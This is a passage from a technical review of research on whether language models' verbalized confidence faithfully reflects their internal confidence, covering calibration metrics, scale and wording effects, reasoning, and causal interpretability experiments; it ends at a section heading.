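Model A's stated confidence distorts the scale but keeps all the information in its internal confidence. Model B states its internal confidence faithfully, but that internal confidence is miscalibrated. Model C always states 70%, which is calibrated overall but does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this last case.

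The Brier score also favours Model C's statements over Model A's. Fleming and Lau explain why by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution.

The variance depends only on accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between the stated numbers. Model A's score is 0.2100 + 0.0442 − 0.0267 = 0.2275. Model C has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. Model A scores worse than Model C, even though its confidence carries information, because its distorted scale adds more to the score than that information subtracts.

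Models A and B state the same numbers, so no measure of their statements can tell them apart. They differ in the size of their internal values, which common instruments don't measure reliably. A correctness probe would give about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in both models, and token probabilities shift with temperature and the surrounding text.

Model C's stated confidence is easier to identify as losing information, because its internal AUROC is 0.71 and its stated AUROC is 0.50. This comparison needs only the order of the internal values. It is best to compute both AUROCs on the same answers, since a different set of questions could change both figures.

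Stated and internal confidence can have similar AUROCs even if one doesn't report the other. A model's internal confidence might be low for doubtful names while its stated confidence is low for obscure topics, and the two could predict errors equally well. A researcher also has to check whether both signals rank individual answers in the same order.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who guesses between two options on every question can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they are right only by luck. As the task gets easier, there is more evidence to base confidence on, and AUROC tends to rise even if the person uses that evidence no better.

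Meta-d′ corrects for this in tasks with two possible answers. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If a model labels 84% of positive reviews as positive, and 16% of negative ones, its d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If the ratings correspond to a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as losing 30% of the evidence behind the decisions when the person rates confidence.

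The ratio can't show where information is lost because, as Guggenmos and Wyart point out, noisy evidence and thresholds that shift from trial to trial lower it in the same way. It also relies on assumptions about how the evidence varies, and they cite work showing that it isn't fully independent of task performance or overall confidence level.

Cacioli argues that meta-d′ doesn't suit open-ended questions at all, because naming a film director isn't a choice between two options. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of data, which pushes their ratio towards 1. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence signal removes:

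(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness).

For Model A, knowing only that 70% of answers are right leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty per answer. Also knowing the stated confidence reduces this to an average of 0.783 bits, which removes 11% of the uncertainty. Model C's stated confidence removes none of it. Cacioli applied this measure to the token probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answering 5,000 trivia questions. The token probabilities removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.85.

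All these measures depend on marking the answers correctly. In earlier versions of the study, Cacioli's automatic scorer often missed right answers inside longer sentences, and for one model it missed 53% of them. Fixing this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 13 percentage points and dropped its confidence signal from first to third most informative of the four.

### Stated and token-based confidence in text models

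In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared token-probability confidence with stated confidence on the same answers from five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, they divided the token probability of the chosen letter by the total for all valid letters. They then asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

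| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token-based | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token-based confidence. Gemma-3-4B, which was right on 16% of the questions, stated an average confidence of about 94%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal gave the same overall result. But on four easier tests, stated confidence sometimes had a lower ECE than token-based confidence, which fits the observation in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not.

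These figures show that the numbers on MMLU-Pro are far too high, but not whether the models behave like Model A or Model C, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination. The token-based ECE also depends on which probability researchers use. Across all five tests, using the letter's raw probability instead of its share among valid labels changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In one case, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

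Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, also measured discrimination. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and calculated the answer's token probability after different preceding texts. To stop long answers from scoring lower, they used the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

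| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token-based, after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token-based, after the full original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token-based measurements have almost the same ECE but mostly err in opposite directions. After the question alone, average confidence was 0.149, usually below the models' accuracy. After the full prompt, it was 0.732 and always above their accuracy. AUROC also moved from 0.568, which a change of scale alone would not have caused, so the ranking of answers by confidence changed too.

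Whether stated confidence seems to lose information therefore depends on where we measure the token probabilities. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than token probabilities measured after the question alone, but slightly worse than those measured after the full prompt. The second comparison is the better test because the model produced its answer after the full prompt. There, stated confidence keeps about four fifths of the token score's advantage over chance, so these models are much closer to Model A than to Model C. The effect of the preceding text also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

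Kim and Kang then tested what affects the stated number by replacing the model's answer with one they supplied. The models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of the pairs they gave both the same number. Rewriting a correct answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 11.4 points in one set of questions, about twice as much. The models did respond to obvious mismatches, giving answers taken from unrelated questions 18% confidence on average.

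This suggests that part of the AUROC of 0.702 may come from recognising hard questions rather than from judging particular answers. A model that states 60% for any plausible answer to an obscure question and 95% for any plausible answer to a common one would separate many right answers from wrong ones without detecting which of two candidate names is correct.

### Models that answer questions about images

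*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals in seven models that take both images and text, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROCs for four open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge.

| Model | MMBench, token-based | MMBench, stated | MMMU-Pro, token-based | MMMU-Pro, stated |
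|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On MMBench, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated numbers did. On MMMU-Pro, the stated numbers did better. InternVL2.5-4B's token probabilities there tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but its stated confidence separated the two fairly well. The stated confidence must have reflected information that the probability of the answer letter didn't contain. A low token-based AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the model has no internal information about its errors.

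One measure isn't enough, because the confidence signal with the lower ECE can be worse at detecting errors. On MMBench, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than its token probabilities, 0.060 against 0.076, but a much lower AUROC for detecting errors, 0.70 against 0.91.

Some of the low AUROCs for stated confidence may come from the scoring. When a model gave no readable confidence, Dang and colleagues recorded 50 out of 100. If a model usually states 90 and sometimes omits the number, this rule ranks the answers without a number lowest, whether they are right or wrong.

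*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a model that behaves almost like Model C. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B to identify the food in 100 photographs, then repeated the test with blurred, compressed, tilted, darkened and otherwise degraded versions. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under all 19 conditions, even when darkness reduced its accuracy from 99% to 22%.

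The stated numbers still had low ECE in most conditions because the model was usually right. Rescaling confidence to fit the clean photographs reduced ECE on them from 0.090 to 0.002, but the same rescaling raised ECE on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. A nearly constant number can match average accuracy on one set of images without indicating that a new set is harder.

The evidence that the model's token probabilities did better than its stated confidence is weaker than the title suggests. On clean photographs, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence had 0.49, but both figures depend on the model's only error. Photographs with strong glare offer a better comparison because the model made 13 errors, and the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.69. On the darkest photographs, where the model made 78 errors, the two signals were about equally poor, at 0.62 and 0.68. The model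 may have had little internal information about its errors there, in which case a perfectly faithful report would not have helped.

### Larger and more capable models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o and three open models with 27, 80 and 671 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. In a separate request, it rated its confidence in each answer using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale the token probabilities but did not rescale the ratings, so comparing their expected calibration error (ECE) would unfairly favor the token probabilities.

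They then let the models decline to answer. The ratings helped predict when each model would decline, even after accounting for its token probabilities. A noisier copy of the token probabilities should have added little. Hidden states just before the answer also contained information about confidence that neither the ratings nor the token probabilities fully captured. This suggests that the two measures may differ partly because each reflects a different part of the internal state.

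When a closed model's token probabilities are unavailable, meta-d′ can partly substitute for them. It compares the amount of evidence shown by the model's choices with the amount reflected in its confidence ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 is the most recent OpenAI model in these studies, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

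The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, over 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. Meta-d′/d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. By this measure, the ratings kept most, but never all, of the evidence behind the choices.

Correcting for difficulty changed some of the comparisons. GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks, roughly in line with its performance, but its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ did not differ significantly. DeepSeek's ratings on the positive-or-negative task had a higher AUROC than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task but a lower ratio, because the higher AUROC came from an easier task rather than from better use of the evidence.

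We can learn little from these results about whether a stated 90% has the right value, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The results also don't show whether the model lost evidence when forming an internal confidence, when converting that confidence into a rating, or when choosing the final number at random.

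## Changing the scale, wording and reasoning to see what moves

Izard and Dehaene shifted people's estimates of how many dots they saw by labelling a single array. Researchers can run a stricter version on a language model, because later text can't change the hidden states at earlier positions. They can have the model name the film's director, take an internal reading at the end of the answer, and then ask for a rating, using a 0–100 scale in one copy of the conversation and a 0–20 scale in another.

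Suppose the internal reading is 0.60 in both copies of the prompt, but the model states 95 out of 100 in one and 15 out of 20, or 75%, in the other. The readings match because the network produced them before the scale appeared. The 20-point difference must therefore arise later, between the internal magnitude and the stated number.

This argument fails if the prompt describes the scale before the model answers, because the scale can then affect the internal reading too. For example, when Kim and Kang added a request for a short guess to a plain question, the ranking of the same answers by token probability changed, even though the request didn't mention confidence.

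The test has limits even when the steps come in the right order. A shift shows that the format affects the stated number, but not that the internal magnitude does. A model that stated 95 out of 100 and 15 out of 20 for every answer would show a shift whatever its internal magnitudes were. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model that always states 95% would also be stable. The test also can't identify which format gives the right value. Part of the shift could come from a second internal magnitude, because the network may form a new estimate while it processes the request.

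### How the scale changes the ratings

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; first circulated as *Rescaling confidence*) varied the confidence scale for six models: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, and four open models from the LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 families. Each model answered 1,000 general knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and rated its confidence in each answer with a whole number. The prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted a rating *c* on a scale from *l* to *u* into (*c* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

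On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

The table gives meta-d′/d′, the share of the evidence behind the answers that is preserved in the ratings. Dai and Wang calculated it by dividing the ratings into high and low confidence, with cut-offs at 0.90 and 0.95 of the scale. The last column gives the lowest rating above the 0.90 cut-off.

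| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | Average of six models | Lowest "high" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 19 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 46 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 91 |
| 20–100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 93 |
| 40–100 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 95 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 97 |
| 0–97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 88 |
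| 0–73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 66 |
| 3–38 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 35 |

All six models did best on the 0–20 scale, as did Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was included only in the comparison of scales that start at 0. Raising the lowest number to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every model's ratio. On the 60–100 scale, 80% confidence should be stated as 92, but ratings bunched near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings spanned 3.1% of the range.

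Some of these differences may come from the cut-offs. A stated 95 counts as high confidence on the 0–100 scale but as low confidence on the 60–100 scale, and a stated 90 changes from low to high when the top of the scale drops from 100 to 97. A model could therefore keep stating the same numbers and get a different ratio. Dai and Wang also calculated d′ from the confidence ratings, which is open to Cacioli's objection that both halves of the ratio then rest on the same data. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it would be a better way to compare the scales. ECE doesn't need this cut-off either, and it averaged 0.10 on the 0–20 scale and 0.13 on the 0–100 scale, which supports a modest benefit from the shorter scale.

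Dai and Wang named the scale in the prompt before the model answered, and they took no internal measurements. They therefore can't rule out that the scale changed the model's judgement as well as how it turned that judgement into a number. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales that start at 0, so the choice among those scales had little effect on how well the models solved the questions.

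When the scale was reversed so that the lowest number meant certainty, GPT-5.2's ratio on the general knowledge questions fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If the model had kept giving high numbers to its best answers, its ratings would have ranked wrong answers above right ones. GPT-5.2 can evidently adjust its numbers to what the endpoints mean.

### Why ratings fall on round numbers

Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the ratings on the 0–100 scale. Irregular ranges weakened this preference but did not remove it. The share was 71% to 83% on the 0–73 scale and 58% to 68% on the 3–38 scale, where only 7 of the 36 available numbers are multiples of five. On the 3–38 scale, 9% to 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

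Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers appear in training text. In two open models, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale, and 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale. These figures show that the preference exists before a token is randomly sampled, but they don't establish its cause.

A general preference for round numbers can't be the whole explanation. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models almost never pick multiples of 10 when they can choose any number in a range, whereas base models don't avoid them. The purpose of the number seems to matter. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when models recommended how to divide up investments, 89% to 100% of their percentages were multiples of five, compared with the 20% that an even spread would give. Models may have learned that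 people usually round percentages that express a judgement.

Models can keep relying on a few confidence values even after training that rewards good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward lowered the ECE of one of them, Qwen3-8B, by shifting its ratings among a few values it used often. Its AUROC did not rise, meaning its ratings became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it, so rarely used values hardly change.

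### What models mean by "unlikely"

Asking for words instead of numbers avoids the tendency to choose round numbers, but it adds another step, converting each word to a percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) measured how 19 models make this conversion. Each model was asked ten times for the probability expressed by each of 11 terms, from "impossible" to "certain", and the results were compared with averages from 20 studies of people.

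The models put the terms in the same order as people did, and gave numbers close to people's, and to each other's, for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other terms somewhat higher numbers than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models' numbers also varied most for this term, and earlier studies found that people split between reading it as near zero and near fifty.

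Negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" may be inflated more than positive ones, but the extra inflation averaged only 2.1 points and was barely significant. Because of the inflation, a reader who gives "unlikely" its usual human value will underestimate the probability the model assigns to it, and would be too reassured by a sentence such as "side effects are unlikely".

Models were more consistent than people about opposites. If "unlikely" and "likely" were perfect opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. The models' numbers added up to about 96 on average, compared with 85 for people.

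Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, asked for a matching word, and asked in a separate request what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25, and four smaller models did worse than that, including Llama-3-8B at 27.7.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers more consistent, but it sometimes led the model to misinterpret the question. In one reply about "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b answered 1 because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

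This experiment concerns the meaning of words on their own, so it doesn't show that a model chooses "almost certain" when its internal confidence is high. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and others, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. A conversion table made from isolated words may therefore be wrong for words attached to real answers.

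### What a word scale loses and adds

A word scale loses some precision, but not much if it has enough steps. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and grouped into ten equal classes, replacing each value with the middle of its class changes it by 2.5 points on average. Grouping also creates ties, which can lower AUROC. But the words give each step a meaning and may make the lower part of the scale easier to use.

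Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the data needed to compare these effects in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested models with about 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The models stated their confidence in three formats: one of ten phrases with its probability range, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)"; a phrase alone; or a number alone. The table averages the results for seven models.

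| Scale | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase with range | 0.104 | 0.738 | 0.277 | 0.696 |
| Phrase alone | 0.101 | 0.749 | 0.259 | 0.704 |
| Bare number | 0.157 | 0.775 | 0.335 | 0.719 |

Bare numbers were the worst calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than phrases did. The phrases therefore seem to have improved the overall level of the ratings but made them slightly less informative. Two of the seven models, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5, were exceptions and had their lowest AUROCs, meaning their worst separation, with bare numbers.

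In small models, changing the answer format can change how answers rank by confidence, as well as the overall level. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels, or decided whether to answer or pass. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. If each format had applied its own consistent scale to the same internal magnitude, the ranking would have stayed much the same.

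Clustering explains some of this disagreement, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little difference in ranking to compare. But the models' decisions were also inconsistent with their numbers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering with a probability *p* of being right earned *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90.

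Larger models may give more stable ratings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the rating scale and the wording of the request and found that larger models' ratings were more consistent across prompts.

### Whether reasoning first improves the rating

Models' stated confidence often matches their accuracy better when they reason before giving it. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical results throughout the tables. This is probably a copying error, so the evidence may cover only five reasoning models.

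Reasoning sometimes improves the scale of a model's stated confidence more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had almost the same accuracy (72% and 73%) and AUROC (0.769 and 0.782), but ECE fell from 0.129 for the ordinary model to 0.042 for the reasoning model. In the GLM family, reasoning also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.675.

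Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model rate its answers again.

| Reasoning text on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

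Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its AUROC, so these phrases mainly affect the level of the rating. Removing the alternatives made both calibration and AUROC worse. Both edits changed the ratings even though the question and the network stayed the same, which shows that the model uses its written reasoning as evidence when it rates an answer.

Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that larger reasoning budgets can increase overconfidence.

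### Reading out a state or creating new evidence

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a model produces a rating by reading out an internal state that already contains its uncertainty, or whether it has to write down several possible answers and then judge how much they disagree. They tested the same R1-Distill model, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, on 270 questions.

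For comparison, they sampled ten short answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. It equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers, so ten identical answers score 0 and an even split between two groups scores 0.69. Sampling used about as many tokens as a short passage of reasoning.

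| Measure | Rating without reasoning | Rating after about 200 tokens of reasoning | Ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, factual questions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, factual questions | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | 27% | 56% | 25% |

Podolak and Verma also gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, only the reasoning text and asked it which answer the first model would give. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the second model's uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as the first model's own ratings, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 respectively. They conclude that the first model has no internal confidence it can report directly and must create the evidence by writing out its reasoning.

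That conclusion is too strong. The ratings for factual questions carried some information before any reasoning, and Yoon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.689 for the same model without reasoning. The two sets of scores from the reader experiment had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual answers. An internal state could also have shaped the text. For instance, if the model wrote "maybe" because it was unsure, a reader would find that uncertainty in the text.

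Hidden states can contain relevant information before the model writes anything. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the state at the end of the question to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. At their best layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.88 for factual questions. Much of this performance may come from the wording of the question, because a classifier that saw only the question's words often did about as well as the probes on early layers.

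What reasoning adds probably depends on the kind of question. In mathematics, accuracy doubled, so the reasoning must have produced information that the model lacked when it answered immediately. On factual questions, accuracy barely changed while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. This fits the idea that the model already gives some probability to several names and can use that information once it has written them down.

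Reasoning may change the internal magnitude as well as its mapping to the stated value, so it can't be treated as a simple change of format. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards in a particular answer. Token probability also becomes harder to interpret once the reasoning text has settled on an answer. In tests of models that handle images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its text rather than concentrated in the answer token.

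### A protocol for detecting a scale effect

1. Have the model answer about 1,000 questions without mentioning confidence. Save each answer and take the internal reading at its end. With 700 right and 300 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015. With 140 and 60, the standard error is about 0.035.
2. Ask for a rating in a separate copy of the conversation for each format. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar design. Useful formats are 0–100, 0–20, 60–100, an irregular range such as 0–73, a reversed scale and ten verbal classes. Include a reworded 0–100 request to separate the effect of wording from that of the scale.
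3. Prevent reasoning between the answer and the rating. To study reasoning, save one passage per question and use it unchanged in every format.
4. Collect about five ratings per answer in each format, convert them to a range from 0 to 1 and average them. Compare average levels, AUROCs and the order of the answers. Judge the rank correlation between formats against the correlation between repeated ratings in one format, since random variation limits both.

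| Pattern across formats | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The level shifts, but the order and AUROC stay the same | Scale effect |
| The level shifts, and AUROC falls because many ratings merge | Scale effect with loss of information |
| The order changes more than it does between repeated ratings | More than a scale effect; the format may change which information the model uses |
| The model states the same raw number, such as 95, on both 0–100 and 60–100 | Habitual number that the model has not converted to the new scale |
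| Converted ratings stay the same in every format | No scale effect, but the ratings may still be unfaithful |

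## Testing whether an internal signal causes the stated confidence

Ratings may keep the same order in every format without depending on the internal magnitude that researchers have measured. A probe's readings could correlate with the stated confidence only because both are lower for obscure films. In that case, erasing the signal the probe reads would not change any of the stated numbers.

Researchers can rule this out only by changing the signal, which they have several ways of doing.

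| Method | What researchers do | What a changed rating indicates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a direction to a hidden state | The rating responds to that direction | The direction may favour certain number words without changing confidence |
| Patching | Damage the answer, then restore one hidden state | That state carries enough information to bring back some of the rating | A state that works only together with others looks useless |
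| Ablation | Replace a hidden state with an average over many questions | The rating depends on something specific in that state | A backup route can hide the dependence |
| Swapping | Insert the hidden state from another question | The state carries confidence, if the rating moves towards the other question's | Anything that accompanies confidence moves with it |
| Attention blocking | Stop one token from drawing on another | Information reaches the rating by that route | The information may also travel earlier or by another route |

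### Confidence forms before the request

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes. It ended with a colon, after which the model stated its rating. The ratings were reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

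The network could compute its confidence while processing the answer and retrieve it later, or compute it at the final colon, after the prompt has requested a rating. The line break comes before that request, so if confidence information in the hidden state at the line break affects the rating, the network must have computed that information before the request.

For steering, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. For patching, they replaced the answer with an uninformative average, which lowered the rating to the lowest class, and then restored one hidden state at a time. As a control, they repeated each test at the token just after the line break.

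| Test | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest effect at layers 21–25 | Strongest effect at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Recovers 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | Recovers nearly all of it in late layers | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, strongest at layer 25 | Partial disruption, growing after layer 30 | No effect |
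| Swapping | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same shift, in later layers | No such shift |

The effects appear several layers earlier at the line break than at the colon, as we would expect if confidence forms after the answer and reaches the colon later. The near-complete recovery at the colon is less informative, because the state there directly produces the rating. Swapping gives the best evidence that the line break carries confidence and not just the content of the answer. Swapping in states from low-confidence answers lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than the changes from swapping states between answers with similar ratings.

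Probes could also recover stated confidence from the control token, even though changing that token's state had no effect on the stated confidence. A researcher using only a probe might therefore have picked the wrong position as the source of the stated confidence.

Attention is the part of each layer that lets a token use information from earlier tokens. Kumaran and colleagues traced the path of confidence information by blocking attention between pairs of positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to the control token. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28. Confidence information therefore passes from the answer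 to the line break, and then to the colon.

The line break is only one of the routes from the answer to the rating. In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking all access to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and blocking all access except the line break's still changed 40%.

The prompt's opening sentence may also have influenced the result. It introduces a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which might lead the network to evaluate the answer before the prompt mentions confidence. The researchers did not test other wordings. They found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics problems, and with a 0–100 scale. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping worked but ablation had no effect. Information about confidence was also present throughout its written reasoning, and the model probably used that instead.

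### More than token probability

Researchers who study human decisions disagree about where confidence comes from. In first-order accounts, confidence is the strength of the evidence that produced the choice, so someone judging which of two displays is brighter feels surer when the difference is larger. In second-order accounts, a partly separate process evaluates the choice. This would explain how people can notice immediately that they pressed the wrong button, which they couldn't do using only the evidence that led them to press it.

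Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest first-order account of stated confidence, which is that it comes from the token probabilities of the model's answer. They tried to predict Gemma's confidence ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, minimum and maximum. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%.

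They also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the network selects the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the rating. They conclude that stated confidence comes from a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

This evaluation draws on more than token probability, but average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changing the state most affected the ratings.

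A broader first-order account is still possible because the six summaries describe only the exact wording of each answer. The answer's total probability across all its wordings might explain more than 10% of the variance.

In Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study, which used multiple-choice questions, the network's state before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, compared with about 20% in the trivia study. Much of the difference is probably because a multiple-choice prompt lists the options, so the network can evaluate them before it answers, whereas a trivia prompt gives it no candidates. The 39% reflects only a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the state to test whether the stated confidence would change too.

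### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

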